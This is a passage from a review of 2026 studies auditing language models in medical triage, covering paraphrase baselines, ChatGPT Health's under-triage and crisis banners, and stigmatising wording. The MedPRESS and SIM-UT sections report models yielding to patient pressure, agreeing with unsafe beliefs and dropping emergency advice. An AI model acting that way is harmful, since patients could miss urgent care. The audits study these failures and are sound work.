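In a later study, *Sense and Sensitivity*, the same group (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from ten doctors with an average of 12 years' experience and tested five models. They took the doctors' majority answer to each original case as correct. GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time on the original cases, slightly more often than the individual doctors, but the colourful edit lowered its accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5's by 15.9.

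The researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the doctors' majority answer stayed the same, because some edits could have changed the right answer. Averaged over the four edits, accuracy still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5 and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1, but by only 1.3 for MedGemma. The doctors' accuracy hardly changed, but this means little because the cases were selected for having stable doctors' answers. These falls are better evidence of a fault in the models than MedPerturb's mutual information, though doctors can give the same yes-or-no answer to two cases that differ clinically.

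The errors went in a different direction from those in *The Medium is the Message*. Most models in the newer study recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did, and the edits often made this worse.

### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

In *The Medium is the Message*, swapping the patient's gender changed self-management answers 7.8 percentage points more often than a repeat run did. Replacing full stops with exclamation marks changed them 6.8 points more often than a repeat run. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the gender swap may have had no more effect than the punctuation.

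In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) develop this problem into a general objection to counterfactual audits. An auditor cannot change a patient's gender in a text without changing words, and models respond to new wording even when the meaning stays the same. If the output flips after a gender swap, the cause could be the gender or the wording. The auditor therefore also needs a paraphrase that changes as many words but keeps the meaning. Only the change beyond what the paraphrase produces is evidence that the model responded to gender.

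Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers about managing at home when Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of a message's tokens (words or parts of words), and 14% when they reworded 60%. They therefore had GPT-5.2 write a separate paraphrase for each edit, with up to 50 tries to match the share of tokens the edit changed. In one message, a 28-year-old woman's arms sometimes hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one token, and so does the paraphrase, which replaces "somewhat" with "fairly" in the description of how intense the ache is.

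They first tried the method on 919 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after removing those where gender was clinically relevant. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers after a gender swap and 14.1% after a paraphrase, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance. A 70-billion-parameter version was steadier overall, changing 7.4% of its answers after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase. The gap between these two rates was statistically significant (p = 0.038), so the larger model did respond slightly to gender.

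The study by Purkayastha and colleagues, in which 20.3% of exam answers changed, has no such comparison. An unknown share of those changes would probably have occurred if the researchers had added any other sentence to the questions.

Yang and colleagues then re-analysed the 100 patient messages in MedPerturb with two Llama 3.1 models. They tested four edits on three questions with five measures of change, for a total of 120 tests across the two models. Only five were significant after correction for multiple comparisons, all for the colourful edit on the smaller model. The table shows the number of questions, out of three, on which each edit had a significant effect by at least one measure.

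| Edit | More change than repeated runs, 8B / 70B | More change than a paraphrase, 8B / 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
| Gender removed | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Uncertain tone | 3 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| Colourful tone | 3 / 3 | 2 / 0 |

Fourteen of the 24 combinations showed more change than repeated runs, but only two showed more than a paraphrase. The two columns use different statistics, so the comparison is approximate. Still, an auditor who had measured only the instability floor could have attributed many of these changes to gender or tone, when other rewording might have caused similar changes.

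### Comparing probabilities instead of counting flips

Four of the five significant results came from measures that use the model's probabilities for each answer. One of these measures is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). If P is the set of probabilities before the edit, Q the set after it and M the average of the two, then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where each sum covers all the possible answers. The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the two versions have no possible answer in common.

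Unlike a flip count, the JSD registers changes that don't cross the threshold. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, the more likely answer stays the same, but the JSD is 0.02. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a flip, though its JSD is only 0.0003. An audit that relies on flips therefore needs many more cases to find the same effect.

Yang and colleagues confirmed this with simulations based on the Llama models' real answers. JSD reliably detected moderate effects that flip rates and mutual information mostly missed. For one question, the smaller model had answered "yes" in 99 of 100 cases, and mutual information detected no simulated effect, however large.

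JSD measures the size of a change but not its direction, so Yang and colleagues used regression to estimate how far an edit moves the probabilities towards one answer. They demonstrated this on 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, where they expected a gender bias. Changing a biography from male to female lowered Qwen3-32B's odds of answering "professor" by nearly 40% on average. The flip rate was only 0.7 points higher than for a paraphrase, because the model was usually too confident for the shift to change its answer.

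These methods need the model's probabilities, which are not available for Claude, for example. They also do not work for free-text replies like those in *The Medium is the Message*.

### Checks on the method, and pain treatment again

A strict comparison might miss real effects, so Yang and colleagues ran a positive control. They swapped the patient's gender and asked the models whether the patient was male. The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger one, far more than after a paraphrase. For a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older, which should not change the answer. The larger model showed no significant effect, and the smaller one showed only a borderline effect on one of five measures (p = 0.046).

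The controls show that the method can detect a very large effect and rarely produces false positives, but not that it would detect a modest bias in 100 cases. The biographies are a better test of that. In a second set of 1,724 biographies, the flip rate did not detect the gender bias in the smaller Qwen model (p = 0.093), although the probability measures and the regression did.

The paraphrase baseline also weakens an early finding of racial bias in pain treatment. Yang and colleagues repeated the *Q-Pain* test on GPT-2, though not on GPT-3. Five of the 28 comparisons between patient identities were significant after correction, and in three of those, the model refused treatment to Asian men more often. But paraphrasing the case also had a significant effect on the probability of refusal in four of those five comparisons, and in 18 of the 28 overall.

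Both edits can have significant effects without those effects being equal. A regression using GPT-2 and two Qwen3 models compared them more directly and found no significant bias against Black or Asian patients relative to the paraphrase baseline. However, the test was one-sided and could detect only bias against these patients. GPT-2's p-value for Black patients was 0.999, so a test in the opposite direction would have given about 0.001. GPT-2 was more likely to offer treatment when the patient was Black, the same direction as the small differences that Young and Matthews found in newer models. This effect was much weaker when the baseline was an irrelevant extra sentence instead of a paraphrase, so it may depend on the choice of baseline.

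### What the re-analysis cannot rule out

An effect may be real even when an audit cannot distinguish it from the effect of a paraphrase. Suppose that, in 100 cases, five answers flip only after the gender swap and five flip only after the paraphrase. The difference is zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +6 percentage points. A gender effect of 5 points would be serious in a clinic, and this audit could not exclude it. Excluding it would have required an equivalence test like the one Young and Matthews used for pain ratings, and probably many more cases.

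The MedPerturb re-analysis also did not test whether the flips went mostly in one direction, so it could have missed a bias like DeepSeek's against women in *EQUITRIAGE*, which showed only in the direction of the flips. Yang and colleagues recommend regression when an auditor expects a bias in a particular direction. A signed paired test would serve the same purpose when only the decisions are available.

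The results may not apply to other models either. The original MedPerturb study included GPT-4 and Palmyra-Med, but the re-analysis covered only the two Llama models, and the larger one ran in compressed form.

Paraphrases can also change the clinical meaning. Even replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" may make the woman's ache sound a little worse. If a paraphrase makes a patient seem sicker, the model's output should change, but that change makes the baseline too high, so a real effect of gender would have to be larger to stand out. Yang and colleagues give this as a reason to interpret their null results cautiously.

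The problem is greater for changes of tone. The colourful version of the sneezing message required 222 token changes to a text of 58 tokens. After 50 attempts, the closest paraphrase had 142 changes, which included new details, such as that the pain was not a sharp stab, and a question about whether the problem was urgent. Only 22% of the paraphrases for such extensive edits came within half a percentage point of the intended amount of change, compared with 98% for the gender edits. The finding that gender had no detectable effect is therefore more reliable than the finding that an uncertain tone had none.

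The gender result also held against a much simpler baseline, which added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" to the original message. Neither gender edit changed the answers significantly more than this addition did. Both tone edits did, but they also changed far more of the text.

### When harmless rewording changes the advice

The paraphrase baseline helps an auditor identify the cause of a change, but it can make an unreliable model look acceptable. The smaller DeepSeek model changed 14.1% of its exam answers after GPT-5.2 reworded part of one sentence, and 14.9% after gender swaps. The difference, less than one percentage point, is the right number for judging whether the model responds to gender. A hospital deciding whether the model is safe to use needs the 14.1% figure, because if the model were diagnosing patients, about one in seven could get a different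 answer depending on how somebody phrased the case.

An audit should report how often the model's answers change between identical runs, after a paraphrase and after the targeted edit. If all three rates are high and similar, the model may be unsafe for everyone even though the audit has found no bias.

A paraphrase baseline separates the effect of a change in meaning from the effect of a change in wording. Tests of typing errors and stray spaces do not need one, because these edits should not change the meaning. If they change the advice more often than repeated runs do, the model has a fault. Yang and colleagues' objection therefore applies to the gender results in *The Medium is the Message* but not to the spelling and spacing results.

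A model that is sensitive to wording in general can also harm some groups more than others. Gourabathina and colleagues chose typing errors and extra spaces partly to represent patients who have limited English or little experience with computers. A model could give the same advice to a man and a woman who send identical messages, but worse advice to people who make more writing mistakes. Testing this properly would require real messages from those patients, since their mistakes may differ from random letters inserted by software.

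## ChatGPT Health tested under sixteen conditions

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, audited a product that patients were already using, whereas most of the LLM audits so far sent prompts to models that a developer might build into a product. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice to the public, on January 7, 2026, and the researchers began entering cases on its website two days later. No clinician checks the advice before a patient reads it, so someone with an emergency could follow a wrong answer and stay home.

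### Four factors and sixteen versions

The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios and made two vignettes from each. One gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They then varied four factors, each with two settings.

| Factor | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Not stated (counted as white) | "Black" |
| Sex | "man" | "woman" |
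| Remark by someone else | None | For example, a friend said it was nothing serious |
| Barrier to care | None | A problem with insurance, transport or work |

Four factors with two settings each give 16 versions of a vignette, so the 60 vignettes produced 960 responses.

This is a factorial design, so every response counts towards all four comparisons. Changing one factor at a time would require separate responses for each factor. To measure the effect of a remark, the researchers could compare the 480 responses with a remark to the 480 without one. Both halves contain the same vignettes and the same mix of race, sex and barriers, so none of those can explain a difference. A factorial design can also show whether two factors interact, such as whether a friend's remark has more effect when the patient is a woman, but none of the study's eight planned tests measured such an interaction.

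For each vignette, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three of the researchers, all physicians, independently chose the correct level using published guidelines. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Half the vignettes had one correct level. The other half were borderline, and the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

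### Two illnesses behind the headline figure

ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). The responses came from four vignettes about either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. In the published peer review of Ramaswamy and colleagues' article, one reviewer questioned whether four vignettes could support such a prominent claim. The researchers then tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta. The table shows how many responses under-triaged the patient.

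| Emergency | With findings | Symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| DKA | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Four textbook emergencies | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Including the textbook cases would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose. The same reviewer pointed out that the 960 responses amount to fewer than 960 separate tests if most of the variations leave the answer unchanged. Testing sixteen versions of one asthma case, for example, shows little about how ChatGPT Health handles other emergencies.

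For DKA, adding laboratory results that confirmed the diagnosis should have made the advice at least as urgent. Instead, under-triage rose from 0 of 16 responses to 5 of 16. Some of those five responses called the patient's normal potassium and creatinine reassuring.

ChatGPT Health also gave overly urgent advice in 65% of responses to patients who could safely have stayed at home, though it never told them to go to the emergency department.

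### OpenAI's reply and the answer format

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, the company said users are meant to ask follow-up questions and add context. The study's prompt prevented this by requiring ChatGPT Health to answer with a single letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first.

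Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that ChatGPT Health would be unlikely to do better with real patients' incomplete messages than with the study's tidy vignettes. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format matters. They gave the 60 vignettes to six other models, using only the version that describes the patient as a man and includes no race, remark or barrier. The table shows the under-triage rate for the four original emergency vignettes.

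| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence score | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Letter only | 21% |

The models appeared to do worse when they answered in free text. But every free-text answer that counted as under-triage advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and many told the patient to go to the emergency department if, for example, a ketone test was high. Two LLM judges reduced this conditional advice to one letter, so the 50% figure reflects their scoring as well as the models' advice.

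A clinician who reviewed some of the answers also disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. If a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours were acceptable for asthma, only 5 of ChatGPT Health's 64 emergency responses would count as under-triage. One clinician's disagreement is not enough to overturn the triage level that three physicians set using guidelines, but the headline result depends on that level.

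Fraile Navarro and colleagues give good reason not to treat 52% as a general rate for LLMs. They did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results are much weaker evidence about whether its advice was safe.

Other details of the format also affect accuracy. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models on the study's cases. Limiting the explanation to two or three sentences raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 59.0% to 74.4% and lowered DeepSeek-R1 7B's from 50.0% to 29.5%.

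### What an odds ratio of 11.7 means

Only one of the eight planned tests was significant. In borderline cases, a remark by a friend or relative made ChatGPT Health more likely to recommend a different level from the one it gave the reference patient, a white man with no remark and no barrier. The odds ratio was 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6).

The recommendation changed in 32 of 240 responses with a remark (13.3%) and 8 of 240 without one (3.3%). That is four times as many changes, or one extra change in every ten responses. The odds of a change, meaning changed responses divided by unchanged ones, were 32/208 with a remark and 8/232 without, which gives an odds ratio of about 4.5.

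The published ratio is higher because it estimates the effect within a single vignette, and answers change much more easily on some vignettes than on others. With an odds ratio of 11.7, a remark would raise the chance of a changed answer from 10% to 57% on one vignette, but only from 0.1% to 1.2% on another. Pooling such different vignettes produces a smaller ratio than the one that applies to each.

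The remark's effect probably wasn't due only to the extra text. Describing a barrier to care also added a statement to the prompt, but the recommendation changed in 23 of 240 responses with a barrier and 17 of 240 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The direction of the effect is less clear. The study's abstract describes friends and family playing symptoms down, but the researchers also used remarks that raised a false alarm. Of the 40 changes in advice, eight of which occurred without a remark, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent. The odds ratio therefore shows that remarks changed the advice, but it doesn't show that they usually made it less urgent. A signed paired test of the reassuring remarks alone would show whether those remarks did so.

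In cases with one correct level, remarks did not increase under-triage, which occurred in 15 of 112 responses with a remark and 20 of 112 without. The researchers suggest that remarks have less influence when clinical signs are strong. The test for borderline cases counted changes in either direction, so the two results are not directly comparable. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 a clear emergency, the symptoms-only DKA case. It recommended the emergency department in all eight versions without a remark but in only one of the eight with one. GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department in all 16 versions.

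### Whether a relative's remark is evidence

Calling this effect a bias assumes that the remark should not matter. A clinician would want to know if a man's wife had seen his earlier asthma attacks and thought he was breathing more easily this time. "My friend said it's nothing serious" contains no such observation, but it could still be weak evidence.

Suppose 20% of patients with certain symptoms have an emergency, and friends reassure the patient in 50% of emergencies and 80% of other cases. After a reassuring remark, the chance of an emergency is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.64), or about 14%. If a 5% chance is enough to justify a trip to the emergency department, the remark should not change the advice. If friends are equally reassuring in both situations, the chance stays at 20%.

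The changes in the study were in borderline cases, where weak evidence can reasonably tip the decision. Thirty of the 32 recommendations that changed after a remark were still at a level the physicians accepted, so most were not clear mistakes. An auditor could learn more by comparing how a model responds to a bare opinion and to a remark that reports an observation. A model that responded equally to both would be giving the opinion too much weight.

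The position of the remark may matter too, because the prompt placed it before the symptoms. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) notes that emergency clinicians also tend to rely too much on what they hear first. Moving the remark to the end of the prompt would show how much of its effect comes from appearing early.

### Playing symptoms down during a conversation

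Longer conversations, which OpenAI says are the intended use, give patients more chances to supply facts but also more chances to steer a model away from good advice. Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, tested 20 models on 600 scripted conversations in which a patient pressed an unsafe belief for five turns. The share of answers that agreed with the belief rose from 5.9% after the first message to 75.7% after the last. It fell partway through, from 58.5% after the second message, which cited the patient's own experience, to 39.0% after the third, which cited friends or family. The messages always came in the same order, so the effect of the type of pressure can't be separated from the effect of the conversation's length.

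Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026), in *SIM-UT*, found the same weakness in health chatbots on WhatsApp. They used an LLM to play patients who minimised their symptoms. At first, a chatbot for women in Kenya kept its emergency advice in only two of nine scenarios. After the developers changed its instructions and the surrounding software, it kept the advice in all nine.

In one scenario, a woman 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less. When she added that she had felt a couple of small movements earlier, the chatbot said this could be normal. Those movements were not enough to make waiting safe, but they were new clinical information, although Mittal and colleagues say that the patients introduced none.

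### Inconsistent crisis messages

ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. One vignette described a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts who had considered a specific method. The banner appeared in all 16 versions that gave only symptoms and in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results. A split this complete is very unlikely to be due to chance, and normal laboratory results do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous.

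The researchers then expanded the test to seven scenarios, and the banner appeared in only 41 of 224 responses. In one of the other scenarios, laboratory results had the opposite effect. The banner appeared in all 16 responses with them and in seven of 16 without them.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also report that the banner appeared more often when the patient had not identified a method (25 of 128 responses) than when the patient had (16 of 96). However, one scenario accounts for 23 of the 25 banners in the first group, and another accounts for all 16 in the second. This is strong evidence that the banner was unreliable, but weak evidence that it appeared more often in less dangerous cases.

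### Why the race and sex results do not show fairness

Race, sex and barriers to care had no significant effect on the recommendations. Among patients who needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 19 of 112 Black patients and 16 of 112 white patients. The counts for women and men were also 19 and 16. The interval for the racial difference in under-triage runs from about 8 percentage points lower for Black patients to 14 points higher, so an equivalence test would fail even with a margin of 10 points.

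Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that the data do not settle the question, but they also describe ChatGPT Health as "showing resistance to sociodemographic biases". Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, goes further and writes that ChatGPT Health did not show the biases found in other studies. Neither of these claims about bias follows from a non-significant result with such a wide interval.

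The supplement to Ramaswamy and colleagues' article shows that the racial comparison contains little information. Of the 35 under-triaged responses, 28 were to the asthma case, where almost every patient got the wrong level, leaving little room for a difference. The ten non-emergency vignettes produced only two. The whole racial difference came from the DKA vignette with laboratory results, in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients. Across the other vignettes, it under-triaged 15 patients in each group. If race made no difference, a split at least as uneven as four to one in the DKA vignette would still occur about 28% of the time.

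The prompts never used the word "white", so the study compared patients described as Black with patients whose race was not mentioned. An effect could therefore have come from mentioning race at all, as in the other triage audits that compared labelled patients with unlabelled ones.

The researchers ran each version only once, so they could not measure the instability floor. ChatGPT Health might under-triage about a third of patients with those DKA results regardless of race, or it might under-triage half of Black patients and an eighth of white ones. Running each of the vignette's 16 versions 20 times would easily show which is true, and would take 320 responses, a third as many as the study collected.

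## Triage choices checked against what happened to the patients

Most of the audits so far show that an edit changed a model's advice, but not that the advice became worse. Patient outcomes are a more independent standard than a nurse's or physician's judgement, but researchers rarely use them. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI triage and telehealth, and the equity findings were projections rather than observed outcomes.

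In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026, Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center used emergency records from Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Massachusetts. They matched each patient who later deteriorated with one who had seemed about equally ill on arrival but did not deteriorate. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), three open-source LLMs had to predict which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and choose who should have priority.

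### One pair, before and after the edit

In a hypothetical example, two men in their sixties arrive short of breath, each with a heart rate of 98 and an oxygen saturation of 93%. Patient A is in intensive care by midnight, and patient B goes home the next morning.

1. The model reads both summaries and gives priority to A, who did go on to deteriorate.
2. The researchers add "17 visits in the past 12 months", one of the study's real phrases, to A's summary. They leave B's alone.
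3. The model reads both summaries again and gives priority to B.

A's symptoms, vital signs and outcome are the same as before. In a real emergency department, the second choice would have sent the doctor to B, the man who recovered, and left A waiting, so the switch counts as harmful. A switch from B to A would count as helpful.

Guessing would be right half the time, and all three models did well above that when the summaries contained only neutral clinical information. The researchers then tested 18 kinds of added detail in 221,556 comparisons, an average of about 4,100 for each model and detail. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports these results:

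- Describing the patient as a frequent visitor caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons.
- A history of psychiatric emergencies caused them in up to 9.5%.
- Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift.

The percentages are the highest for any model and hospital, so the typical effect was smaller. The edits also covered age and substance use, but UT Southwestern lists frequent visits and psychiatric emergencies among the details with the strongest effects.

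The change in a model's accuracy depends on helpful switches as well as harmful ones, so the rate of harmful switches alone does not show how much accuracy was lost. Suppose a model chooses correctly in 700 of 1,000 pairs, and an added detail causes 94 harmful switches and 20 helpful ones. The model is then right in 626 pairs, a loss of 7.4 percentage points. If there were 94 of each, its accuracy would not change, and the switches could all be noise. Stigmatising wording did more harm than neutral wording in every comparison, which is better evidence against noise because random switches should affect both alike.

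The results also depend on whose summary the researchers edited. They added the stigmatising details to the summary of the patient who later deteriorated, so any detail that lowered that patient's priority was bound to cause harm. If they had added "17 visits" to B's summary instead, the same response would have made the model look more accurate. The test shows what can happen to a very sick patient who is described this way, which is the most important case for safety, but not whether frequent visitors are at lower risk than other patients with the same symptoms.

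*Characteristics for Low, High and Very High Emergency Department Use* cites a systematic review in which frequent users were 2.2 times as likely to die as other emergency patients. Their risk on any single visit could still be lower, but the label "frequent user" is a poor reason to assume that a patient is at low risk.

The null result for race is harder to interpret. Several earlier triage audits found that models rated Black patients as more urgent. If the researchers added race to the sicker patient's summary, that tendency would have produced helpful switches, and a count of harmful ones would have missed it. Adding the label to the patient who stayed stable would reveal it. The label could also harm some models' choices without doing so consistently across models, and Jarrett himself says that "bias varies by model".

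### Stigma and medical facts in the same phrase

To test the effect of wording, Jarrett and colleagues compared neutral phrases with stigmatising ones. The stigmatising phrases did more harm by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Two of the pairs were:

| Neutral | Stigmatising |
|---|---|
| "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" | "17 visits in the past 12 months" |
| "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" | "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" |

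These phrases differ in medical content as well as tone. "Multiple chronic conditions" is a reason to worry about a patient, but it doesn't indicate how often the patient visits. Part of the gap between the phrases could therefore come from a sensible response to the neutral phrase.

In the drug-use pair, however, the extra facts give a nurse good reason to treat the heroin user as more urgent. Somebody who injected heroin today could stop breathing from an overdose or have an infection of the blood or heart valves. A patient on maintenance therapy, a prescribed drug that prevents withdrawal, is usually in less immediate danger. If a model rates the heroin user as less urgent, that is a worse mistake than the word "stigma" suggests. An auditor could separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the facts by adding a third version that gives the same facts neutrally, such as "the patient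 injected heroin earlier today".

In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing only the tone. They wrote neutral cases about sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, then replaced up to 21 phrases in each while keeping the vital signs and laboratory results the same. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" became one who "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'". Nine LLMs chose among four treatment options, which the researchers scored from 0 for the least intensive to 100 for the most.

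Stigmatising language moved all nine models towards less intensive care. A single stigmatising sentence changed their decisions significantly, and more sentences had a larger effect. Language that cast doubt on the patient's symptoms lowered the treatment scores most. The patient's name, age, gender and race had far less influence than the wording.

Even these edits sometimes changed the facts. In one, an examination "limited by discomfort" became one with "poor effort", which is a different finding. The scoring also counts more care as better. For a patient with obesity and knee pain, a score of 100 required both an MRI and a referral to a surgeon. A model that dropped the referral would lose points, although the patient might not have needed surgery. Huang and colleagues have good evidence that stigmatising language reduces the care a model recommends, but no data on patient outcomes to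 show how often the reduction would cause harm.

Making the models reason for longer reduced the effect without removing it. Having a model rewrite the note in neutral language before choosing a treatment worked less well.

### Social details tested without outcomes

Two other audits tested a wider range of social details but had no data on patient outcomes. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) gave records from 220 emergency visits to GPT-4o mini. Zhang wrote a favourable and an unfavourable sentence for each of 32 proxy variables, which are facts such as insurance or neighbourhood that can stand in for race or income. For about three-quarters of the variables, the two sentences led to significantly different average ESI levels.

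This approach can reveal a bias that a test using race labels would miss. The model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severe illness, and in the hospital's records, white patients were more likely than equally urgent Black patients to arrive that way. A model could therefore give white patients priority even without data on race. But ambulance patients may also be sicker than their vital signs suggest, so outcomes are needed to determine how much weight the model should give to ambulance arrival.

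Some of Zhang's sentences also contain medical information. One describes a patient who left hospital within the past two weeks, and another describes a patient who fears a violent partner. For some variables, both sentences moved the triage level in the same direction. Zhang concludes that the model reacts to certain words without understanding them, but the study had no irrelevant sentence for comparison, so adding any text could have caused the change.

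In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested ten LLMs on 352 emergency visits by children. They instructed the models to judge only clinical severity and to ignore details including race, language, insurance, housing, previous visits and psychiatric history. They then added one such detail at a time.

The researchers also ran the original cases five times. Seven models gave the same levels every time, and two were nearly as steady. The tenth gave the same level in all five runs for fewer than 4% of cases, so they excluded it. For the remaining models, random variation explains almost none of the changes.

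Despite the instruction, MedGemma-27B-IT and GPT-OSS-120B each changed about 41% of their triage levels when the researchers added a detail. Qwen2.5-7B changed 16%, and a version the researchers had trained further on triage cases changed 5%. The researchers did not test the models without the instruction, so it may have helped somewhat.

The table shows how often details of opposite kinds moved the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B's level in each direction.

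| Added detail | Less urgent | More urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 2.6% | 15.6% |
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.0% |
| No recent emergency visits | 19.6% | 3.1% |
| Several visits for similar complaints | 19.3% | 6.0% |
| No psychiatric history | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| Psychiatric diagnosis and hospital stay | 1.7% | 14.2% |
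| No substance use | 10.8% | 2.3% |
| Active substance use disorder | 19.9% | 6.5% |

An auditor who looked only at the row for several visits would conclude that the model neglects frequent visitors. But having no recent visits lowered the urgency just as often. The model may treat almost any reassuring or routine remark as a sign that the child is well. Compared with the opposite detail, substance use made the patient less urgent, while homelessness and psychiatric history made the patient more urgent. The psychiatric result is the reverse of what Jarrett and colleagues found, though in different models and with children. (Some of the edits are also implausible, since few young children have had treatment for a substance use disorder.)

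Aljohani and colleagues checked that the further-trained model had not become steady by ignoring every change to its input. When they added that the child was having a seizure, the model raised the urgency in every case, while the ordinary version did so in 86%. But they had trained the model largely on urgency levels assigned by nurses, so it could still repeat the nurses' mistakes. Comparing its levels with the children's outcomes would help reveal those mistakes.

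### What past outcomes cannot settle

Outcomes are also an imperfect standard, because treatment affected which patients deteriorated. Treatment probably also made very high blood pressure look less dangerous in the intensive-care risk curves. According to *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, a model that correctly estimates patients' risk without treatment will appear to overestimate risk if some of the patients received effective treatment.

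Treatment can also distort a comparison between two patients. Suppose both have the same infection, with a 40% chance of deteriorating if they wait for antibiotics and a 10% chance if they get them at once, and a doctor happens to treat one first. The chance that only the patient who waited deteriorates is 0.40 × 0.90, or 36%, and the chance that only the patient treated first does is 0.10 × 0.60, or 6%. When exactly one deteriorates, the patient who waited is therefore the one in 86% of cases (36 ÷ 42). The patients were equally urgent on arrival, but an audit would usually mark a model wrong for choosing the one the doctor treated first.

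This problem could be worse for stigmatised patients if staff make them wait longer. *Individual predictors of frequent emergency department use* notes that physicians may feel less empathy for frequent visitors. In *Depression is associated with longer emergency department length of stay*, Edmondson, Newman and colleagues (2012) studied 120 patients with unstable angina or a type of heart attack. Those with depression spent longer in the emergency department before getting a hospital bed. If such delays make patients sicker, their outcomes partly reflect how staff treated them.

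The choice of outcome also matters. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* warns that a model trained to predict "death or intensive care" will give high scores both to patients about to die and to patients whom doctors would already have chosen for intensive care. An audit that counted intensive care as deterioration would partly reward a model for matching the doctors' decisions.

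Even a perfect prediction of who will deteriorate would not be enough to decide which patient a doctor should see first. One patient might have a 50% chance of deteriorating whether a doctor comes now or in two hours. Another might have a 5% chance if a doctor comes now and a 30% chance if the doctor comes in two hours. Only the second patient benefits from being seen sooner, even though the first is more likely to deteriorate.

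*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a partial remedy, which is to predict each patient's outcome under a particular treatment. For triage, that would mean estimating the patient's chance of deteriorating with and without a wait. Randomised trials are the best source for such estimates. Ordinary records can also work, but only if researchers can account for why staff saw some patients sooner. One reason could be a nurse's impression of the patient, which may not be in the record.

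None of this can explain why the models in Jarrett and colleagues' study changed their choices, because each pair had the same treatment and outcome before and after the edit. But it is uncertain how many of the switches would have harmed somebody.

The researchers recommend that hospitals compare a triage model's choices with past patients' outcomes before letting it influence care, because once the model is in use, its choices help determine who waits, and so who deteriorates. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) therefore argues that hospitals should monitor how a model changes treatment and patients' outcomes, instead of focusing on how well it predicts.

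## How clinicians respond to biased advice and to counterfactual explanations

Most of the audits so far tested a model on its own, but in a hospital a doctor or nurse usually reads the model's advice before acting on it. Biased advice might do little harm if clinicians reliably caught it, but this is hard because they see only the advice for their actual patient and, unlike an auditor, can't compare it with the advice for an altered version of the case.

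### The same chest pain in a white man and a Black woman

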